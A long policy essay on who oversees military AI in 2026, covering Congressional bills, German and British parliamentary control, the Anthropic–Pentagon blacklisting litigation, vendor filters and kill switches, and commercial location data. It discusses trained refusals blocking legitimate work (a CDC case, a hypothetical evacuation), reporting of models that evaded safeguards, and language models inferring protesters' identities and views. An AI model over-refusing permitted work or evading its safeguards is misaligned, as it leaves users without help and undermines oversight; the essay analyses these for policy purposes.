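Much of the committee's language came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted that language into the base text. The draft of the Coons bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the secretary sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by the level of human judgment each needs to limit the risk to troops and civilians. This is more useful than a single standard, but because the secretary does the sorting, a department in a hurry could place a dangerous tool in a category that requires little human judgment.

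The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly got a provision on human authority over lethal force into the defence bill. Kelly's bill applies to AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, but it defines the use of force as kinetic force against a target. Jamming a hospital's communications would apparently not count, even if patients died as a result.

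Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), sets design and safety requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It would therefore cover weapons that the directive exempts from senior review because an operator is supposed to pick the target. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would go further than the committee by banning AI from nuclear targeting as well as from the decision to launch. That would protect some of the information a president relies on. The Democrats' other proposals, including one by Elissa Slotkin, contained more specific protections against domestic surveillance than the committee adopted.

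The U.S. Senate text of Gillibrand's bill also covers firms that supply frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), and it defines a contract to include fine-tuning, hosting and integration as well as the original sale. In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for firms with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

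Those firms would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They would also disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material.

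The Banks–Gillibrand bill could give officials information that they now get only if a vendor volunteers it. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, so Congress would have to ask for them. The seven-day clock starts only when somebody finds the problem "material", and the vendor will usually be the first to judge that. In the warehouse case, the firm saw its update as an improvement, so it would have had nothing to report until after the strike. A small company that sells one targeting tool for $30 million would also fall below the bill's threshold.

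### Where the 2027 defence act stands

None of these proposals appears to be law as of early December 2026. The yearly defence act is usually a dependable bill to attach them to. *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the most recent act was the 65th in a row and passed both houses by wide margins. But in July 2026 the House passed its version of the next act by only 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification.

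Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. The vote to bring it to the floor was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed, and the Senate withdrew the motion on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). In September, the watchdog group POGO (2026) expected the two houses to begin negotiating a joint text, with the Senate possibly relying on its committee's bill. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong AI rules in the act (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). A mid-November summary of the Senate's spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, still cited the committee's bill as the 2027 act.

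The AI provisions reached the negotiations, but no agreed text seems to be public, and it is too early to say which of them will last. The Senate never debated the committee's bill on the floor, which makes it easier for negotiators to trade away a clause that few senators have defended in public. If the two houses don't finish by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, the bill dies and the next Congress has to start again, though it could copy the June text.

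The dispute over Iran also shows a drawback of putting AI rules in a bill this large. Senators who blocked the bill because of the war also blocked autonomous weapons rules that many of them wanted.

### Germany and Britain

The German government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces into operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled this in 1994, and it gives the Bundestag a power that Congress lacks in practice. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and can withdraw its consent later. In an emergency the government may act first, but it has to seek approval at once and end the operation if the Bundestag refuses.

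Like a commander's order for a drone mission, a mandate of this kind has limits on area and time and an expiry date. The Bundestag could refuse to approve a deployment unless the listed capabilities exclude autonomous attacks on people. But the legal ceiling applies to the number of soldiers, so a force of 200 people with 2,000 autonomous drones might stay well under it and do far more damage than 1,000 infantry. A mandate for such a force ought to limit the weapons too.

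Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has considered whether the government needs parliamentary approval to deploy soldiers who supply information instead of firing weapons. In 2003, shortly before and during the invasion of Iraq, German crew members flew over Turkey in NATO's AWACS surveillance aircraft, which carry radar but no weapons. The court ruled in 2008 that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval, because there was a concrete expectation that the crews would be drawn into fighting. By similar reasoning, sending German soldiers abroad to run targeting software for an ally might require approval. Software that runs in Germany and sends target lists to an ally's headquarters is a harder case, because no soldiers are sent abroad.

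The Bundestag also controls purchases closely, because defence contracts above €25 million go to its budget committee. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, who were part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming Germany's Heron TP drones and said the public debate had been too short. The committees approved the weapons in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Critics can fairly say that the refusal delayed the army by more than a year, but it also forced the government to explain how it would use the drones before it had them.

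German soldiers can complain directly to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, whom the Bundestag elects, without going through their superiors. A soldier operating an AI system who thinks it is mislabelling buildings could use the same route, provided the commissioner's staff can understand the complaint.

British law doesn't require a vote in Parliament before military action. A convention of holding one developed after the 2003 vote on Iraq, and in August 2013 the House of Commons rejected strikes on Syria by 285 votes to 272. David Cameron, the prime minister, accepted the result. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria without a vote and explained them to Parliament afterwards. Because a prime minister can set the convention aside when time is short, it gives little protection against weapons valued mainly for their speed. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a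 House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems wanted Parliament at the centre of decisions about autonomous weapons, and pointed out that Parliament's oversight depends on getting information early enough to anticipate problems.

### Slowness, leaks, expertise and party

Legislatures are slow, as US defence budgets show. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces spent a whole year under a continuing resolution, which mostly extends the previous year's spending, for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and by 23 November Congress had still not settled the year's defence spending, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. A legislature that works at this pace should not write limits on a particular model or a maximum error rate into law, because the technology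 will have changed before the vote. Requirements to keep records, test updates and report failures stay useful much longer. For example, a rule that an official must sign for every change in scoring would have made sense for the software of 2016 and will probably still make sense in 2036.

Secrecy need not prevent legislative oversight. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy handled nuclear secrets for decades, and the intelligence committees now receive reports on covert operations. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since a list of a drone's weaknesses would help an enemy, but officials leak too, often to win an argument over policy. Section 1061 offers a workable compromise, with the reason for a waiver in the open and sensitive details in an annex. Congress could use the same form to ask how many weapons were reviewed and how many were rejected.

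Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995. The GAO has since built up a science and technology team, and the Congressional Research Service writes briefings, but neither replaces a few engineers who work for a defence committee, hold clearances and can read a test log. Twenty such people at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year. That is about 50 cents of every $100,000 in a $1.1 trillion defence budget.

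Party loyalty is probably the hardest objection to answer. Legislators from the president's party have little to gain from embarrassing the defence secretary, while those from the other party may be more interested in a scandal than in a software fault. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found in *Investigating the President* (2016) that Congress, particularly the House, investigates the executive more when the opposing party holds the majority. A legislature's independence therefore depends partly on the last election, although a drone's test results need careful review whichever party wins.

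In 2026, the House split almost entirely along party lines, but Republican senators included the Democrats' text on autonomous weapons in their own bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon while one party controlled both. Legislators seem more willing to cross party lines on testing and records than on whether to fight a war. Annual reports required by law also help, because no committee chair has to decide to request them.

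Control of both houses passes to the Democrats in January 2027. *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026) reported in mid-November that Republicans had only a few weeks left to pass what they could. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and largely write the first draft of the next defence act. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee is already discussing a $1 trillion cap on defence spending. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so new limits on autonomous weapons will need Republican support or a place in a bill the president wants. Committees can investigate without either, and one could subpoena the Minab findings in its first weeks.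 If the Pentagon refused to hand them over, though, a court fight might outlast the two-year Congress.

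## What vendors can control, and the risks of relying on them

A vendor can sometimes act much faster than a court or a congressional committee. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can read a customer's requests and cut off access the same day. But armed forces do much of their sensitive work on classified networks, which they keep separate from the public internet, and a vendor may not be able to see how its model is used there.

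### What a firm can see and stop

Firms have six main ways to control how customers use a model. The best public evidence on how these work on a classified network is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. The right-hand column is based on the order, except for the last row, which relies on OpenAI's account of its own Pentagon contract.

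| Means of control | On the firm's own servers | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy (a contractual list of forbidden uses) | The firm can look for breaches and close the account | The policy still binds the customer, but the firm can neither see nor block a breach |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests, and the firm can see which | The model may still decline them, but the firm doesn't find out |
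| Filters (separate software that checks requests and answers) | The firm sees warnings and can block a request at once | Claude Gov's filter records risk scores that the firm can't read, and it can't block anything |
| Hosting | The firm or its cloud partner can inspect use and cut off access | The government or a contractor runs the model, so the firm can do neither |
| Updates | The firm can replace the model when it likes | The firm offers a new version, and the government tests it and decides when to install it |
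| Engineers on site | They add little, since the firm already has the logs | Staff with security clearances see what users show them and can refuse to help |

On a classified network, a vendor has only the customer's promise to follow its usage policy. Anthropic, for example, would have to learn of a breach from an official, a contractor or a newspaper. It could then refuse to renew the contract or sue, but the facts it would need to prove in court might be classified.

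Trained refusals are the only control that keeps working without human involvement. During training, developers reward a model for declining certain requests, and every copy of the model retains this behavior. But it is hard to limit refusals to the intended requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

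Testing can find such refusals if they are common. Suppose a model declines one legitimate request in 10,000. Testers who try 1,000 typical requests have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a refusal, and they would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance. A headquarters that makes 50,000 requests a day would average five such refusals a day. The firm can shorten the testing by telling testers which subjects it trained the model to avoid.

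Deployed models are updated differently from ordinary software. The copy on the network doesn't change by itself, and the firm cannot alter it directly. To change the model's behaviour, the firm must train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. If the network in the warehouse case worked this way, the vendor alone couldn't have changed how buildings were scored. Someone on the government's side must have accepted the new version, and may have tested it badly.

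A vendor's on-site engineers may notice misuse that no filter would catch, such as a targeting cell using a summarising tool to rank houses as targets. But secrecy rules may prevent the engineers from telling their own managers, so the firm can remain unaware of misuse that its own employees have seen.

### From a contract to a blacklist

Claude became the first of the most advanced models to run on classified American networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, as Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. The Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. By January 2026, the company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans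 and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", meaning it could use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits set by the vendor. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He presented both limits as conclusions about how the models fail and said they weren't meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

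In a strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a forum post critical of Hegseth, quotes a passage from the strategy that calls for models "free from usage policy constraints". The dispute with Anthropic therefore followed from a general policy, although two episodes made it worse.

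According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions apart from its usage policy. The other episode concerned the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

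Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel firms to supply what national security requires. Together, these threats treated Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

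Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it.

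The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. They never reached an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two courts and two statutes

The company had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under one of the statutes. The California case, before Judge Rita Lin, concerned section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

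Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She read the section as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. The department had raised no supply-chain concern in two years of using Claude, and its four-page justification was written only after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract, although the department's own rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Officials also hadn't given Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand or shown that they had considered milder measures.

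The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The D.C. Circuit's case concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the supply of AI during a war (chronology in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Their questions at the May hearing suggested how they would divide. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental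 black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that the 2018 act covers manipulation of a product by "any person" and doesn't require a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the definition depended on what the company does to Claude, not why. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch didn't settle the matter, because the firm shapes each new version through training and the department can't use old versions forever. On free speech, the majority concluded that the department had excluded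 the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

Henderson thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive, because it appears in the statute beside words like "sabotage". She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, and Lin accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes. The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin's account seems stronger, since a department that believed a supplier might sabotage its software would be unlikely to offer that supplier a new contract the next day.

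The majority's worry about reliability is still fair, because a commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer similarly objected that Lin had discounted the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

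But every vendor shapes its models through training, and every model may refuse or fail unexpectedly, so the majority's reasoning would let the department exclude almost any vendor. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its limits openly and kept to them. Other firms may decide it is safer to accept the department's terms and keep their doubts about a model to themselves. Officials would then know less about what they buy.

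On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A week later, seventeen former officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

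On 10 September Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models and would move the rest by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. The Pentagon could therefore change suppliers, but doing so took about six months. The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, while Maven still used Claude.

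### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It published some of the wording, then revised it a few days later after criticism. Google's agreement is known mainly from press reports of April 2026, beginning with one in The Information. Both firms accepted some form of an "all lawful uses" term, but their contracts also include language on the two subjects on which Anthropic had refused to concede.

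| Subject | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Forbids lethal autonomous warfare | Forbids directing them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | States that the model isn't intended for them without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance at home | Forbids mass surveillance of Americans | Forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, in line with existing law | States that the model isn't intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
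| Filters | Record scores that the firm can't see | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |
| Operational decisions | No role for the firm beyond the two limits | No right for the firm to approve operations | No right for the firm to control or veto lawful operations |

Under OpenAI's clause on weapons, a drone that passed the senior review could apparently use an OpenAI model without a person approving each target, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require that approval. The clause refers to the January 2023 version of the directive, and OpenAI has said that later policy changes won't loosen its terms. If the rewrite that Trump ordered in June relaxes the directive, the two sides may disagree about which version applies.

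OpenAI may have more technical control than Anthropic did, even though it accepted all lawful uses. It described a system that runs only in the cloud, with its own filters and with cleared engineers involved. If that description is accurate, OpenAI can block requests on a classified network, whereas Anthropic, which the department called a supply-chain risk, could not even read them. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though as a competitor he had reason to say so. Outsiders can't check either claim because the filters and most of the contract are secret.

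Google's agreement, as reported, gives the company the least to enforce. Saying that a model "isn't intended" for a use expresses a preference but doesn't prohibit that use. Google must also reportedly adjust its filters on request, so it can't rely on them to enforce that preference.

### Starlink near Crimea and Microsoft in Israel

In two earlier cases, the firms did have direct control over their systems. In September 2022 Ukraine sent naval drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk at first stated that he had ordered engineers to switch off the coverage. Isaacson then corrected this. Coverage near Crimea had not been active, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to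 extend it there. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and later cited American sanctions on Crimea as another obstacle.

On the corrected account, SpaceX broke no promise and withdrew no service. Yet one businessman had decided within hours whether a naval attack could succeed, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters could remove him for it. He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but governments should have made that judgment. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which at least let officials negotiate such matters in advance.

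The Microsoft case is a stronger argument for vendor oversight. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records and hadn't read the customer's data.

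Microsoft applied a published rule after an investigation of several weeks, and it continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. No Israeli institution had publicly stopped the surveillance. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed it, and an earlier review had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the first article, so Microsoft's withdrawal probably didn't end the surveillance.

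### What firms know and whom they answer to

Firms know their models better than anyone in the chain of command does. The people who trained a model have seen it fail thousands of times and may know that it misreads sarcasm in intercepted messages or becomes less reliable with long documents. Anthropic's view that Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably was a technical judgment of this kind, and a department that disagreed could have tested it. But engineers don't know what an operation is for, so they can't judge whether a strike is worth its risks.

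A firm can also warn the public about things officials would prefer to keep quiet. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in silence, the public would know much less about what the department wants from AI, and several of the bills before Congress might not exist. States that hire private suppliers tend to hide more from their legislatures, as Deborah Avant found with private military companies, so a supplier willing to speak publicly can help offset that secrecy.

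But firms are unreliable overseers over the long run because they can change their limits. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, the programme from which today's targeting software grew, and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 and made its classified agreement with the Pentagon the next year. Relying on Google to keep AI out of targeting would at most have delayed its use.

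A contract worth up to $100 million a year gives a firm a reason to overlook a customer's conduct, but objecting may also benefit the firm financially if a reputation for principle attracts other customers. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own publicity. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive prevailed, and a firm that makes a good decision for commercial reasons may reverse it when those reasons no longer apply.

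Who controls a firm also varies between firms. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described the unusual structure in the filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, leaving ordinary shareholders with almost no control. The founders lose their control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

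This structure may help the firm refuse a profitable contract, since investors who want the revenue can't outvote the founders. But it doesn't make the firm's authority any more legitimate, because seven founders and a few trustees can decide what an army's main model may do, and no voter chose them or can dismiss them. At a company controlled by its shareholders, pension funds and other investors would make that decision, and they have no better claim to it.

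### Models that the government can replace

NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, is meant to reduce dependence on vendors through purchasing. Besides the clause on changes to models, it includes a provision meant to prevent vendors from being able to disable the AI systems that national security agencies rely on. This provision changes little for a model like Claude Gov, because Anthropic already has no access to it. It matters more for models that run in a vendor's cloud, software that stops when a licence expires, and filters a firm operates itself. OpenAI's filters could be hard to reconcile with the provision if they can block a request that the government considers lawful.

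To comply fully, a vendor might have to place a working copy of the model on government machines, with no remote check of its licence. This reduces safety, because if the vendor discovers that attackers have planted a fault in the model, it can only warn the department and hope that somebody acts. Removing the vendor's ability to shut the model down therefore makes sense only if a named official has that ability instead, with staff on duty to receive such warnings.

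The clause also can't require a firm to keep improving its product. An army that holds a copy can use it for years, but the model will fall behind newer ones, and enemies will learn its weaknesses. For this reason Michael prefers several suppliers. He told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes every month or even every week.

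A model is harder to replace than a standard part because a new model with the same error rate can make different mistakes. Suppose the warehouse software runs on a model that misjudges 40 buildings in a test of 2,000, and a possible replacement also misjudges 40. If only ten of those buildings are the same, the switch introduces 30 new mistakes, and operators who have learned where the old model fails won't expect them. The department would have to repeat its tests and retrain the operators before it changed models. It could then run both side by side for a while and examine the cases where they disagree.

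Contracts can make this easier or nearly impossible. The government needs rights to its own data, to the instructions and test results it has built up around a model, and to the connections between the model and other software. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Pentagon's approach to such rights as conflicted. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a strategy for acquiring them, and within five months it was in a dispute with one of its most important suppliers.

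Using several models reduces the department's dependence on vendors but doesn't end it. Maven kept working after it lost Claude because Palantir could connect it to other models, so the department still relies heavily on Palantir. It also has few models to choose from, and one of them, Grok, belongs to SpaceX, which refused Starlink coverage near Crimea. SpaceX acquired Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026.

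### Disclosing, declining and vetoing

Hegseth and Trump called Anthropic's position an attempt at a veto, while the company called it a refusal to supply a service it thought unsafe. Much of the dispute becomes clearer if one separates three things a vendor might have: a duty to disclose its product's limits, a right to decline work, and a power to veto operations.

Before a sale, every vendor should have to tell the department's testers which requests the model will refuse, where it fails, who can read the filters' records, and whether anyone outside the government can change or stop the system. It should also have to report new faults as it finds them. Officials would then learn what the vendor knows without giving it any authority. A firm that hides a limit on its model deserves a penalty far more than one that discloses it.

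Firms should also keep the right to decline work, which Thayer accepts. A firm may refuse a whole class of uses when it signs a contract, and may leave after a notice period long enough for the army to switch, perhaps six months judging by the Pentagon's experience. The state can buy elsewhere or build its own model. But the right means little if using it can ruin the firm. Anthropic stood to lose at most $100 million a year from losing its contract, but it estimated that the government's full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much.

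No vendor should have a veto, meaning the power to decide whether a particular operation goes ahead. Anthropic's two written limits weren't a veto, since they covered general classes of use and the department knew about them before it bought the model. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, a phone call for permission during an operation would have given Anthropic one. Musk's decision on Crimea had the effect of a veto even though SpaceX had only declined to extend its service, because the attack depended on its answer by the time the request came. Governments can avoid that position by agreeing with the vendor on where a service will work before they plan an operation around it.

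A trained refusal can also act as a veto that nobody consciously exercises. If a model stops helping halfway through an evacuation because a message mentions nerve gas, the firm in effect made that decision months earlier, without knowing the evacuation would happen. Officials who know about the refusal in advance can choose another model or keep a manual procedure ready. If they don't know, the crew will be the first to discover it, during the operation.

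Denying firms a veto has a drawback in cases like the warehouse. Suppose an engineer at the vendor realises the evening before the strike that the new version misidentifies crowded shelters as ammunition stores. The firm can't switch the software off. It can call the official who holds the switch, and if that official does nothing, it can go to the test office and the defence committees and refuse to supply the next version. But none of those steps is certain to stop the strike in the morning.

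## The risks of leaving oversight to the executive alone

The official who could have switched off the warehouse software that evening works for the executive. The executive already holds most of the powers that matter in an emergency, which is part of the case for letting it oversee military AI alone.

### The case for executive control

Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that one person can act with more speed and secrecy than a group, and that voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI. It attributes public trust in the armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process and ends with the troops. On this view, an outside overseer with its own veto would break that chain.

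Speed matters more with AI than with most weapons, because the best model may be out of date within months. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy (Department of War, 2026) calls for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has also said that one private company can't set the US military's rules, as Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*.

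Supporters of executive control don't claim it is unlimited. The Constitution, statutes and the law of war still bind the president. Michael has argued that surveillance needs no further restriction because law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans.

The executive should probably hold most of the powers over military AI, because voters can remove a president but not a vendor's engineers, and somebody has to decide quickly in a war. But if the executive holds all of them, its own lawyers decide how far existing law limits it.

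### Buying what the government would need a warrant to demand

Suppose a Space Force intelligence unit protects a satellite ground station outside a city of two million people. Somebody has cut the fence, and the unit suspects a foreign power. Its analysts want to know whose phones have been near the station in the past year.

Investigators looking for evidence of a crime could demand a person's location records from a technology company, but they generally need a judge's warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtained a suspect's location history from Google, even though it covered only a short period. Google had recorded the phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

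The analysts could also buy similar data from a broker, who gets it from ordinary phone apps. *Surveillance for Sale* (Criminal Legal News, 2026) points out that neither *Chatrie* nor *Carpenter*, an earlier ruling on phone records, decided whether the government may buy such data. The question is open because the Fourth Amendment doesn't regulate sales on the open market, according to *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022). *Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) found that most government bodies that buy such data have concluded that buying it is a valid way around the amendment.

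Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the reasoning in *Chatrie* undermines that view. If using an app doesn't mean sharing your movements with the state, it shouldn't matter whether the state paid for the data. But until a court agrees, the unit's lawyers can choose the reading that suits the unit, and the purchase counts as a lawful use.

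The unit still has to follow internal rules. The *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), issued by the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies (ODNI), has each agency's own lawyers decide whether it has the authority to buy sensitive data. The agency's head or a delegate then approves the purchase. In urgent cases the agency may buy first and do the analysis afterwards.

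The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) classes persistent location data on Americans as extremely sensitive and requires a colonel or civilian equivalent to approve searches of it in advance. Searches must be specific, and legal and civil liberties officers review the safeguards, although the service has few civil liberties officers. These rules should restrain a careless analyst, but they would do less to prevent searches for a purpose the leadership shares, because everyone who applies them works for the executive.

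Next, the unit connects the data to a language model. Older software mostly matched records that shared a name or a phone number. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes studies in which language models identified people from the content and style of their writing, and inferred political views not stated in the text. An analyst who started with the fence can then ask who attended protests against the war and who seems to organise them. The intelligence policy forbids adverse action against people "based solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, but if a protester's phone also passed near the fence, the analyst has a second reason for acting against them.

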